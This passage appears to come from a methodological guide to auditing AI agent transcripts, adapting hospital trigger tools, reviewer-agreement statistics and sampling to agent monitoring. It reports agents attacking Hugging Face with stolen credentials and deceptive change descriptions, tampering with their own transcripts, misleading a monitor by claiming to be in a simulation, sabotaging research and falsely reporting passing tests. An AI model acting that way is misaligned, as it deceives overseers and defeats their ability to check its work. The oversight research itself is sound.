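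Flagging a transcript when either model objected raised sensitivity to 78% for tool problems and 61% for unclear answer formats, but it also produced more false alarms. The higher sensitivity is usually worth the extra false alarms in the first stage of a two-stage review.

These figures are rough. The 74% for tool problems could be anywhere from 42% to 100%, because the sample contained few confirmed cases. The graders had also seen the scanners' output, which may have biased their judgements towards it. Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring a scanner's sensitivity to within about eight percentage points requires around 100 confirmed cases. If one transcript in ten contains the problem, someone has to read 1,000 at random to find that many. At the 1.8% rate that Transluce found for severe overselling, they would have to read more than 5,500.

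### Using rules to decide what a model reads

Fixed rules and model scanners can also work together. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) used rules to choose which of an agent's actions Claude Sonnet 5.5 should examine. The model then judged each chosen action in light of the agent's earlier actions. They tested the system on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, including some where simulated colleagues pressed the agent to do something unsafe.

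| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model examines every action | 81.5% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Starting rule selects actions | 37.0% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules select actions | 72.8% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

When the model examined everything, it detected 66 of the 81 unsafe runs. With the tuned rules, the system detected 59 and used less than a third of the tokens. The starting rule selected any action that could change something or send information out. Under that rule, the model did nearly three times as many checks as with the tuned rules but caught only half as many unsafe runs. The better rules may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers tuned the model's instructions at the same time.

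The model caught ten unsafe runs only when it examined every action. In five of them, the rules had skipped the relevant action. One of these actions was a final report, which no rule covered. Two were browser clicks that the log recorded by element number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. A company that wants good triggers may therefore need to improve its logs first. In the other five runs, the rules had selected the relevant actions, but the model judged them too leniently to flag the run.

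The tuning also shows why auditors should test triggers on fresh transcripts. The tuned system detected 95% of unsafe runs among the 80 runs the researchers had used for tuning, but only 78% in a second set and 72.8% in the final test. If an auditor writes a rule after reading about a known failure, checking that the rule finds that failure shows almost nothing about whether it will find others.

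Even the final figure may overstate performance in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues left out runs on which two earlier assessments disagreed. They also counted a run as detected if the provider's safeguards stopped the model from examining it. More than half of the test runs were unsafe, so the study is weak evidence of how many false alarms the rules would produce in a company where nearly all runs are safe.

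### Keeping or dropping a trigger

A simple way to compare triggers is to count the confirmed failures each one yields per hour of reading. At the hospital limit of 20 minutes a record, a reviewer reads three transcripts an hour, so the hourly yield is three times the trigger's positive predictive value. A trigger that just meets the 20% standard yields 0.6 confirmed failures an hour, or one every 100 minutes.

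Suppose a company has 1,000 transcripts, 40 of which contain a failure. The counts below are invented.

| What reviewers read | Transcripts | Hours | Failures confirmed | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 333 | 40 | 0.12 |
| Runs with any tool error | 600 | 200 | 30 | 0.15 |
| Runs that repeat a failed call three times | 45 | 15 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Runs whose changes someone reverted | 30 | 10 | 12 | 1.20 |

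The trigger that flags any tool error finds the most failures overall, but reviewers would find almost as many per transcript by picking transcripts at random. The company should drop this trigger or limit it to repeated errors, which quadruples the number of failures found per transcript reviewed.

Whether to keep the narrower trigger depends on what it adds to the other triggers. Suppose nine of its 45 transcripts also had a reverted change, so reviewers would have read them anyway, and six of those nine contained a failure. The narrower trigger then adds 36 transcripts and three failures. Reading those transcripts takes 12 hours and yields 0.25 failures an hour. That is less than half the trigger's apparent yield but twice the yield of random reading, so the trigger is worth keeping if the company has time for the extra reading.

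One round of results is weak evidence for dropping a trigger. If nine of the 45 transcripts a trigger flagged contained failures, its true predictive value could plausibly be between 11% and 34%. A trigger that has fired ten times without finding a failure might still have a predictive value of 25%.

The severity of the failures a trigger finds also matters. A trigger for unexpected outside connections might find one failure in 100 hours and still be worth keeping if that failure is a break-in at another company. The effort of reading matters as well, so a trigger as weak as Anthropic's screen for internet access is worth using only if a model does the reading.

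## Reading the selected transcripts and measuring how far reviewers agree

After triggers select transcripts, reviewers decide which ones contain a failure. Two careful reviewers can disagree about the same transcript. For example, if an agent tests half the features it built and then writes that "everything works", one reviewer may call this a false report while another considers it loose wording. If reviewers often disagree like this, the failure rate depends on who read the transcripts, so auditors need to measure agreement before they trust the rate.

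### Why 97.5% agreement can be poor

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of records on which two reviewers reach the same verdict. It misleads when failures are rare, because two reviewers who mark almost nothing will agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

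Chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer says yes. If one says yes at random to 10% of records and the other to 20%, both will say yes on 2% of records and both will say no on 72%, so chance agreement is 74%.

An ambulance study shows how large the correction can be. Howard, Pillay and colleagues (2018), in *Application of the emergency medical services trigger tool to measure adverse events*, adapted the hospital method for Qatar's national ambulance service. Two senior paramedics separately read 710 patient records. One trigger was low blood oxygen in a patient whom the crew had not given oxygen or help with breathing. The paramedics agreed about this trigger on 692 records, or 97.5%, but kappa was only 0.297. Only one set of counts fits these figures:

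| | Reviewer B: trigger present | Reviewer B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: trigger present | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Reviewer A: absent | 14 | 688 | 702 |
| Total | 18 | 692 | 710 |

With these totals, the two paramedics would agree on about 684.4 records by chance. They agreed on 7.6 more, out of a possible 25.6 more, and 7.6 divided by 25.6 is 0.297. At least one of them marked the trigger in 22 records, but both marked it in only four. Nearly all of the 97.5% agreement comes from records in which neither marked it.

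Raw agreement can even rank triggers in the wrong order. The paramedics agreed less often about a large change in blood pressure, on 88.3% of records, but kappa was higher, at 0.52, because that trigger was much more common. Neither paramedic ever marked either of two other triggers, so agreement on both was 100% and kappa was undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. That agreement is no evidence that the paramedics would recognise either trigger if it occurred.

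Kappa falls as failures become rarer, even if the reviewers stay equally good. Suppose two reviewers each recognise 80% of failures and wrongly mark 2% of failure-free transcripts as failures, and their mistakes are independent.

| Transcripts with a failure | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 0.67 |
| 2% | 96% | 0.35 |

Kappa is therefore not comparable between audits where failures are rare and audits where they are common. It makes sense to measure agreement on the triggered transcripts, where failures are more frequent, and to publish all four counts as well as kappa. Readers can then calculate positive agreement, the share of all "yes" marks that the other reviewer matched. For the oxygen trigger, this was 8 of 26 marks, or 31%.

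### How far hospital reviewers agree

The systematic review cited by Kannukene and colleagues found a mean kappa of 0.65 among reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool, with raw agreement between 83% and 94%. By a widely used convention, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is moderate and one between 0.61 and 0.80 is substantial, so the mean is just inside the substantial range.

Some teams agree with each other much less than average. *Triggers and trigger tools*, a primer from the US health research agency AHRQ, describes a Swedish study in which five teams read the same random sample of 50 hospital admissions. Every reviewer had at least three years' experience with the tool. Together, the teams found 42 different adverse events, but 29 of those (69%) appeared on only one team's list. The teams' rates ranged from 27 to 100 adverse events per 1,000 hospital days.

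Agreement between pairs of teams, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, and 50 records are too few to measure it precisely. AHRQ's description of the agreement as only slightly better than chance is therefore too harsh as a general verdict. But if one hospital looked almost four times as dangerous as another, the difference might come only from which team read its records.

When only one team lists an event, the other four may have overlooked it or seen it and decided it did not count. More careful reading would help with oversights, and a clearer definition would help with differences of judgement. Reviewers can show which happened by recording each candidate they dismissed and why.

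Teams are more consistent with their own earlier judgements, at least on simple questions. In *An evaluation of the Global trigger Tool method*, Norwegian teams re-rated records they had reviewed before. Their two answers on whether a record contained any adverse event matched 84.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. They were less consistent about how many events it contained and how severe those were. Because harm rates depend on the number of events, this may help explain why the experienced team in *Test-retest reliability of an experienced Global Trigger Tool review team* (Bjørn, Anhøj and Østergaard, 2021) could not reproduce its own harm rates. For agents, the share of runs with at least one failure is probably a safer main figure to report than the total number of failures.

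Consistency within a team does not guarantee that another team would agree. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, an expert team reviewed 25 patients' records again after a year. Kappa was 0.74 between the team's two reviews but 0.24 between different raters.

The same study gives some support for using triggers. In its first review, the team found ten drug injuries linked to triggers and 24 through wider reading of the charts. A year later it found all ten again, but missed two of the 24 and added two new ones. The numbers are small, but triggers may make reading more repeatable by directing reviewers to the same passage each time.

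Reviewers agree least on questions about blame. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a Dutch study, reported a kappa between raters of 0.66 for whether an adverse event had occurred and 0.03 for whether it might have been preventable. The researchers suspected that agreement on preventability was low because the term had not been defined. Reviewers in an agent audit could disagree for the same reason if their form asked whether a model "should have known better" without specifying what evidence would settle the question.

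### Why one study found 49% and another 95%

Agreement between reviewers does not show how many failures they find. In *Performance characteristics of a methodology to quantify adverse events over time*, Sharek and colleagues (2011) tested this in ten North Carolina hospitals. Each hospital's own reviewers and a team hired through a contract research organisation applied the Global Trigger Tool to the same records, ten per hospital for every quarter from 2002 to 2007. Experienced users of the tool then reviewed a tenth of the records, and the researchers scored both groups against those reviews.

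The results look nothing like the 94.9% sensitivity that Classen and colleagues reported for their hospital A.

| Reviewers | Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' own teams (Sharek) | Experienced users of the same tool | 49% | 94% |
| Outside teams (Sharek) | Experienced users of the same tool | 34% | 93% |
| Research team at hospital A (Classen) | Full reading of the records | 94.9% | 100% |

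Differences between the reviewers seem a likelier explanation for the gap than the choice of standard. Classen and colleagues used a single research team, and two of the paper's authors, Griffin and Resar, had written the tool's manual. Sharek and colleagues tested ordinary teams across ten hospitals. Classen's reviewers also faced what looks like the harder test, since people who read complete records should find more harm than people who follow a trigger tool's shortcuts. However, Classen's figure counts harmed patients rather than separate injuries, which makes a high score easier to reach.

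The experts in North Carolina may also have made mistakes. If they listed 100 events and 20 of them were not adverse events, a hospital team that correctly left those out could score no more than 80%. The kappas in that study were between 0.40 and 0.60, low enough to allow many such disputes. *The global trigger tool*, an evidence review published by the New Zealand government, concludes that nobody can reliably establish the accuracy of trigger tools because there is no true gold standard.

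An organisation starting to audit its agents should probably expect its reviewers to perform more like the North Carolina teams than Classen's. If so, they could miss half of the failures in the transcripts they read. Correcting the failure rate for such errors is a separate step in the audit.

The hospitals' own reviewers also did better than the outside teams on every measure, perhaps because they knew where colleagues recorded things and what was normal on their wards. A company's engineers have the same advantage with their own agents, but they have more reason than outside reviewers to excuse a failure.

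### What training, paired reading and adjudication change

Training probably improves agreement, but the evidence is mostly indirect. AHRQ considers it likely that reviewers' training and experience strongly affect reliability. *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* describes a programme in Sicily that gave 199 reviewers in 71 teams the same training and protocol. The programme did not measure agreement between reviewers, so it cannot show whether the training improved it.

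Kannukene and colleagues planned a better check. Before using their trigger tool, two physicians and ten nurses would review the same five simulated cases and have to reach a Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two reviewers, of at least 0.60. Their review teams would also get a manual with examples for every trigger and practise on real charts. Five cases are very few, but an audit of agent transcripts could use more. Every new reviewer could review the same 20 or 30 transcripts, including some with borderline failures, before judging any that count towards the results.

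Continuity within the review team also seems to matter. *Is inter-rater reliability of Global Trigger Tool results altered* tested the effect of replacing team members. Three teams reviewed the same 120 records, and the replacements did not affect the results as long as one of the non-physician reviewers stayed. Teams develop unwritten rules for awkward cases, and the person who stays can pass them on. It would be safer to add each new rule to the manual as it emerges.

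Having a second person read each record helps mainly by catching events the first reader missed. If one hospital reviewer finds about 75% of events, as Griffin and Resar estimated, two would find about 94% between them, provided their misses were unrelated. The real gain will be smaller because some events are hard for everyone to spot.

In adjudication, reviewers settle their differences by discussion or refer them to someone else. The two paramedics in Qatar disagreed 129 times about whether a trigger was present, but sent only six cases to a third reviewer. The Swedish study *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* compared the findings of two teams that applied different review methods to the same 350 orthopaedic admissions. If one team had missed an event, the researchers returned it to that team's physicians. The combined process identified 160 events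 in 105 of the records, and the methods differed mostly over less severe harm.

Reviewers produce a better final list if they discuss their verdicts, but auditors have to calculate kappa from the verdicts reviewers gave before talking, because agreement afterwards will be close to perfect however well the reviewers originally read the transcripts. Adjudicators who see only disputed records also can't correct a mistake that both reviewers made.

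### What agreement between models measures

Language models can read far more transcripts than people can, and two models can easily read each one. A high kappa between them does not prove that their reviews are good. Potts and Sudhof searched chat transcripts for failures that users had not mentioned. They measured how agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a sample of 10,000 conversations changed with what the models read.

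| What the models read before judging | Kappa for type of failure | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript | 0.62 | 86% |
| A list of tagged signals | 0.84 | 94% |
| Both | 0.77 | 91% |

The list contained the signals, such as user frustration, that three models had tagged beforehand, and it showed where their tags agreed. Potts and Sudhof chose the list without the transcript for their main analysis because it produced the highest agreement among reviewers.

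Agreement rose partly because both models were now judging the same short summary, so any mistake in it would affect both verdicts. Adding the transcript lowered kappa from 0.84 to 0.77, perhaps because the models then found details that the summary lacked or interpreted them differently. Some of that disagreement could reflect better judgement by one of the models.

Agreement was also much lower in the first step, when models tagged the signals about the AI's behaviour. Kappa averaged only 0.47 there, and was 0.49 for factual errors and 0.20 for unstated assumptions. The final labels depended on these tags, so the 0.84, which covers only the last and easiest step, does not measure the reliability of the whole process.

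The "walkaway", where a user leaves without complaining, is an extreme case. Kappa between the two models was 0.16 when they read transcripts and 0.81 when they read the list. Agreement rose because the list gave both models the same grounds for deciding, not because it made it easier to know whether the user left satisfied.

Even two models that read the full transcript independently can agree and be wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 transcripts contain a failure, and both models find the same ten and miss the other ten. They agree on every transcript, so kappa is 1, but they have found only half of the failures. Models could miss the same failures because they were trained on similar data, because auditors gave them the same flawed instructions, or because the agent's account misled both. In the PyPI case, the agent's claim to be in a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor.

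Using models from different developers should make shared mistakes less likely, but doesn't rule them out. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) had three models from different families score simulated coding sessions for behaviour such as cheating on impossible tasks. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and works for scores on a scale. Alpha was 0.63 to 0.75 for the behaviour scores, but 0.15 or less for how realistic each session seemed, apparently because most realism scores fell within a narrow band. The same effect occurred in the ambulance study, where there was too little variation for the reviewers to show that they agreed.

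Slater and colleagues first used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused to score many of the sessions. Two other sessions were too long for one of the replacement judges. Auditors should count such cases separately, because a refusal doesn't mean the session had no failures, and the transcripts that models refuse to score may well be the most worrying.

Comparing models' verdicts with human verdicts is more informative than measuring agreement between models, and it can reveal large differences between the models, as Mohl and colleagues found for flaws in AI tests. Human verdicts can also be wrong. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that human auditors were not significantly better than chance at telling deliberately sabotaged research from honest work.

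### What went wrong when models read 1,300 long transcripts

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows what it is like to use model reviewers on real agent transcripts. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so even if each transcript were only that long, reading all 1,300 would take about 65,000 hours.

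The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often managed large groups of subagents and produced well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of model access, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

This is about $300 per transcript, although the money also paid for analysing more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. Auditing ten transcripts every two weeks at that price would cost about $80,000 a year. Most coding sessions are far shorter than these runs, so an ordinary audit should cost much less.

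The analysis agents made several kinds of mistake:

- One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- The search for altered transcripts overlooked, among others, the agent that had set up the message board used in the attack.

The analysis agents were also too charitable. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had given the change an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to check the write-up, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound more worrying than it was, because other agents on the message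 board had approved the change.

A second opinion from the same model made the account worse. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript, so two copies of the model could easily agree on an excuse that a person would reject at once.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer also created a conflict of interest, because it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no case of the model lying about the transcripts, but could not rule this out and thought it would probably have missed such lies.

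Loose definitions also made the results uncertain. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of interfering with the scoring. Both figures could be correct, but an auditor who changed the wording of the question between two audits could report a large change in the agents' behavior when there was none.

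Better instructions to the analysis agents helped somewhat. METR still thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but it considered the investigation completely infeasible in the time available without the agents. It therefore makes sense to let models do most of the reading and to design the review around their known mistakes.

### A working protocol

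The following procedure combines the hospital methods with precautions against the errors described above. No published work seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. Two reviewers judge each triggered transcript separately. They don't see each other's verdicts, which model powered the agent, or whether a user complained. For a large audit, both can be language models. They should come from different developers, and neither should be the model that powered the agent.
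2. Both reviewers work from the original transcript. A summary or a list of signals can help them find their way around, but it should not replace the record.
3. Both fill in the same form. It asks what the agent did, which instruction or limit this broke, what the agent told the user, and how severe the result was. The possible verdicts are "failure", "no failure" and "cannot tell". Reviewers also list anything suspicious that they dismissed, and any part of the transcript they did not read.
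4. Every verdict of "failure" needs an exact quotation and the number of the step it came from. Software checks that the quotation appears at that step. This catches invented evidence cheaply, though a genuine quotation can still be taken out of context.
5. A verdict of "no failure" needs evidence too. If the agent claimed that tests passed, the reviewer has to cite the command that ran them and the result.
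6. The auditors save the original verdicts and calculate agreement from them before anyone discusses a case.
7. A person decides every case in which the reviewers disagree, either of them answers "cannot tell", or both find a failure. The person also reads a random sample of the transcripts that both reviewers cleared, because shared mistakes will be there.

In the earlier example, an agent fixed a payment form and reported that all tests had passed. The first reviewer quotes the claim, finds no test command in the transcript and records a false report. The second finds that the agent handed the testing to a subagent, and records no failure. A person then resolves the disagreement by reading the subagent's log, and finds that the subagent ran the tests for the login page but none for the payment form. The person confirms the false report and adds a rule to the manual that reviewers must check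 which tests a subagent ran.

If both reviewers had accepted the subagent's summary, a person would have seen the case only if it had been in the random sample. That sample is also the only part of the procedure that can show that a high kappa is misleading, so auditors should not drop it to save time.

The human work is manageable. Suppose triggers select 100 transcripts. Both models label 20 as failures and 68 as free of failures, and their labels for the other 12 conflict or are uncertain. A person who reads the 20 labeled failures, the 12 unresolved transcripts and a quarter of the 68 has 49 to judge. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 16 hours, compared with about 67 hours combined if two people each read all 100.

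The hospital limit of 20 minutes works only if the reviewer doesn't have to read the whole transcript. The reviewer can start with the instructions and the agent's final message, then read the quoted steps and the actions around them. For a run of several million tokens, even that may take hours. Auditors should allow more time for such runs instead of replacing them with shorter ones, since the longest runs give an agent the most opportunities to go wrong.

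Before relying on model reviewers, auditors should also compare the models' judgments with those of people who reviewed the same transcripts without seeing the models' output. They should report sensitivity and specificity for each type of failure, because a model that reliably detects a deleted database may be poor at detecting a misleading summary.

### Outside reviewers and their terms of access

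A company's staff know its systems best, but they have reasons to interpret transcripts leniently. Outside reviewers can check a sample of the staff's verdicts. The usefulness of this check depends on what the company lets the reviewers see and publish.

METR is unusually open about the terms of its work at OpenAI. Its only compensation was free model access. OpenAI chose the period to investigate and could remove any non-public information from the report. The two sides agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, and METR states at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

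METR's investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and could only request data. They could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The public report could contain only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100. METR had to paraphrase some of the others, so readers cannot check those against the originals.

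Reviewers can also lose independence without any formal restriction. METR acknowledges that it considered how its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An outside reviewer who hopes to be invited back will always face some of this pressure, which is a good reason to agree on the right to publish before the work begins.

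OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, then invited METR's investigators back twice and supplied broader data after they pointed out gaps. With the extra time and data, METR significantly expanded and revised its report. Its agreement with Anthropic provides an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators.

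For a routine audit, a company could write similar terms into a short agreement. The outsiders would draw their own random sample from the full list of runs and receive the complete transcripts, including the agent's reasoning and any subagent logs. They would record their verdicts before seeing the company's. They could also question the staff who built the system, which may reduce the disadvantage outside teams had in North Carolina. The agreement should also cover who pays, what the company may remove from the published report, and whether the outsiders may disclose that something important is missing.

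## Estimating how many failures the triggers missed

Reviewing the triggered transcripts lets auditors estimate how many failures the triggers caught, but not how many they missed. Suppose agents complete 200,000 runs in a month, and triggers fire on 8,000 of them. Reviewers read 400 of the 8,000 at random and confirm a failure in 60, or 15%, so the 8,000 probably contain about 1,200 failures. If the other 192,000 runs contain 100 failures, the triggers caught 92% of the total, but if those runs contain 10,000, the triggers caught only 11%. Reviewers would confirm about 60 failures in either case, so auditors can't use that count to estimate the triggers' sensitivity, which is the share of all failures they catch.

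The number of adverse events a review finds can depend heavily on the trigger tool, so a low count may not mean that little harm occurred. *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events* applied two trigger tools to two groups of 100 hospital patients with similar ages and lengths of stay. With the first tool, reviewers found triggers in 75 patients but only one adverse event. With the second, they found triggers in 87 patients and 30 adverse events. Reviewers also spent longer on each file with the second tool, a median of 29 minutes against 19, so closer reading may explain part of the gap.

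To find out what the triggers missed, auditors have to read some transcripts in which no trigger fired. A random selection of these is called an untriggered sample.

### How researchers and lawyers check what they set aside

In the Harvard study, 22,378 records met none of the screening criteria. Physicians did not read these records, and the study counted no adverse events in them. Brennan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 89%, but that figure comes from repeating the screen on a small sample, not from physicians reading these records.

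If 1% of the patients who met no screening criterion had suffered an adverse event, that would have added about 220 to the 1,278 events the physicians found. At 5%, it would have added about 1,100 and nearly doubled the total.

Meng and colleagues read every record that their triggers had passed over, and Classen and colleagues had a second team read every sampled record at one hospital. Both could do this because they had only a few hundred records. Most studies include no such check. According to Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues, an earlier review found only one Global Trigger Tool study that reported a negative predictive value, the share of untriggered records that contain no adverse event.

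Lawyers have a more practical method for large collections, called an elusion test. When one side in a lawsuit has to search a huge set of documents and hand over the relevant ones, software helps sort them. The legal team then reads a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many are relevant.

*There is no one size fits all sample size*, from the electronic discovery association ACEDS, gives the example of a team that found about 4,000 relevant documents and discarded about 100,000 others. The team then read 1,078 of the discarded documents and found three relevant ones. The 95% interval for the share of discarded documents that are relevant is 0.06% to 0.81%, or 60 to 810 documents. The team had therefore found between 83% and 99% of the relevant documents.

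ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded pile can overstate how much the search found, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged. For the company above, that would include the 340 triggered transcripts in which reviewers found no failure. If a second reading of 100 of them turned up two failures, the estimated number of failures in the 8,000 triggered runs would rise from 1,200 to about 1,336.

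### A worked estimate

The company's auditors now read a random sample of 600 of the 192,000 untriggered transcripts and confirm three failures. That is a rate of 0.5%, or about 960 failures across all 192,000.

| | Runs | Transcripts read | Failures confirmed | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fired | 8,000 | 400 | 60 | 1,200 |
| No trigger fired | 192,000 | 600 | 3 | 960 |
| Total | 200,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 2,160 |

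The triggers' estimated sensitivity is 1,200 divided by 2,160, or about 56%. Dividing the raw counts of confirmed failures, 60 by 63, would wrongly give 95%, because the auditors read one in 20 of the triggered transcripts but only one in 320 of the untriggered ones. Each failure in the untriggered sample therefore represents 16 times as many runs as one in the triggered sample.

The negative predictive value is also misleading here. It is 99.5% even though the triggers missed nearly half of the failures. When failures are this rare, almost any large set of transcripts will be more than 99% clean.

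Three failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for 3 in 600 runs from about 0.10% to 1.46%, so the triggers could have missed between about 200 and 2,800 failures, which puts their sensitivity between about 30% and 86%. The lawyers also found three documents in their sample, but their interval was much narrower because their discarded pile was only about 25 times as large as the set of relevant documents they had found. The untriggered pile here is 160 times as large as the estimated number of triggered failures, so a small error in the rate has a much bigger effect.

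The estimate of 1,200 is also uncertain because the true rate among triggered runs could be between about 12% and 19%. But this adds little to the overall uncertainty, so extra reading time is better spent on untriggered transcripts. If the auditors read 6,000 of them and found 30 failures, the interval for sensitivity would narrow to between about 47% and 65%. At 20 minutes a transcript, the reading would take 2,000 hours instead of 200.

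Auditors could also read a larger share of the transcripts they consider risky. Suppose 12,000 of the untriggered runs had access to a live database. The auditors read 300 of these and find six failures, then read 300 of the other 180,000 and find one. They estimate 240 failures in the first group and 600 in the second, for a total of 840. Applying the pooled rate of seven failures in 600 transcripts to all 192,000 runs would give 2,240, because risky runs are overrepresented in the sample. Auditors who sample unevenly have to record each run's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

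The triggers could also have missed many failures even if the auditors found none in the sample. If a share p of transcripts contain a failure, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen transcripts is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 600 transcripts, the rate could still be as high as 0.5%, which would mean 960 missed failures. The triggers' sensitivity would then probably be at least 56%.

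Auditors can also use the estimated total to judge how complete voluntary reporting is. If users reported 90 failures that month and reviewers confirmed them all, those reports covered about 4% of the estimated 2,160. Given the uncertainty about the untriggered runs, the share could be about 2% to 6%.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

These estimates assume that reviewers judge every transcript correctly. False alarms are a particular problem in the untriggered sample, because nearly all of its transcripts are clean. Reviewers who wrongly marked one clean transcript in 200 as a failure would report about three failures in a sample of 600 that had none.

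If auditors know how often their reviewers make mistakes, they can correct the rate. Reviewers' "failure" verdicts come from real failures they recognised and clean transcripts they misjudged:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity and specificity here describe the reviewers, not the triggers. The formula is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models used as judges.

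Suppose reviewers mark 2% of a random sample as failures and recognise 80% of real ones. The corrected rate depends heavily on their specificity:

| Reviewers' specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 1.27% |
| 98.5% | 0.64% |
| 98% | 0% |

If the observed failure rate is 2% and reviewers' specificity is 98.5%, about 15 of every 20 transcripts marked as failures are false alarms. At 98% specificity, false alarms alone would account for the whole observed rate, and below that the formula gives a negative number. Specificity is hard to measure this precisely. If reviewers correctly clear 985 of 1,000 transcripts known to be clean, their true specificity could be anywhere from about 97.5% to 99.2%, and the corrected failure rate anywhere from zero to about 1.5%.

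The same problem affects model reviewers that perform well on other tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points, and checked it on 164 pairs with known answers. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of the 94 others, a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. That accuracy is good enough when similar pairs are common, but a transcript reviewer with the same accuracy would wrongly mark 3.2% of clean runs as failures, three times the company's estimated failure rate.

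That study included the uncertainty in the model's accuracy in its intervals for the corrected rates, as an audit should. It also had to assume the model was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs. A reviewer's accuracy on short agent coding runs may not carry over to runs with thousands of steps, so the transcripts used to measure accuracy should resemble the ones in the audit.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to allocate human labels that narrows the interval. When failures are rare, auditors will usually need many labels for clean transcripts, because a small error in specificity can change the corrected rate a lot.

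More labels will not make the corrected rate reliable if the reviewer is barely better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the reviewer flags real failures more often than clean cases. If the difference is small, the correction's denominator is close to zero and, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, the result becomes unstable. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 60%, for example, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

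In an extreme case, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared a deployed food-ordering agent's automated quality gate with human review of 100 test conversations. The gate passed all 100, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects. The observed rate and sensitivity were both zero and the specificity was 100%, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. By the rule of three, the gate's true sensitivity could be as high as 13%, but the correction still has no flagged conversations to work from.

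This happened because the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed check. It ignored the quality scores from the language model that judged the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, that model noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed all 125. Auditors should therefore check that a model reviewer's findings are counted in the results before they try to correct the rate it reports.

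Another approach starts from the failure rate people find and uses the model only to adjust it. Suppose people find failures in 0.5% of the 600 untriggered transcripts. A model marks 2% of the same 600 as failures and 2.3% of all 192,000, which suggests the sample contained slightly fewer failures than average. The simplest version adds the difference of 0.3 percentage points to the human rate, giving 0.8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refinement called PPI++, which adds only the share of the difference that makes the estimate least variable. This method doesn't require separate estimates of the model's sensitivity and specificity, but people still have to read a random sample.

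For the example company, the simplest precaution is to have people confirm every failure in both samples, which should remove most false alarms. Reviewers will still miss some failures. If they recognise 80% in each group, the real totals are 1,500 triggered failures and 1,200 untriggered ones, and the triggers' sensitivity remains 56%. But they may well do worse on untriggered transcripts, where nothing directs them to the right passage. If they recognise only 40% of the failures in those transcripts, and still 80% in the triggered ones, the triggers missed 2,400 failures and their sensitivity is 38%.

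Reviewers should therefore read untriggered transcripts in full. Mixing the triggered and untriggered samples and hiding which transcripts had triggers would also help keep reviewers from expecting the untriggered ones to be clean.

### Estimating the total from two overlapping searches

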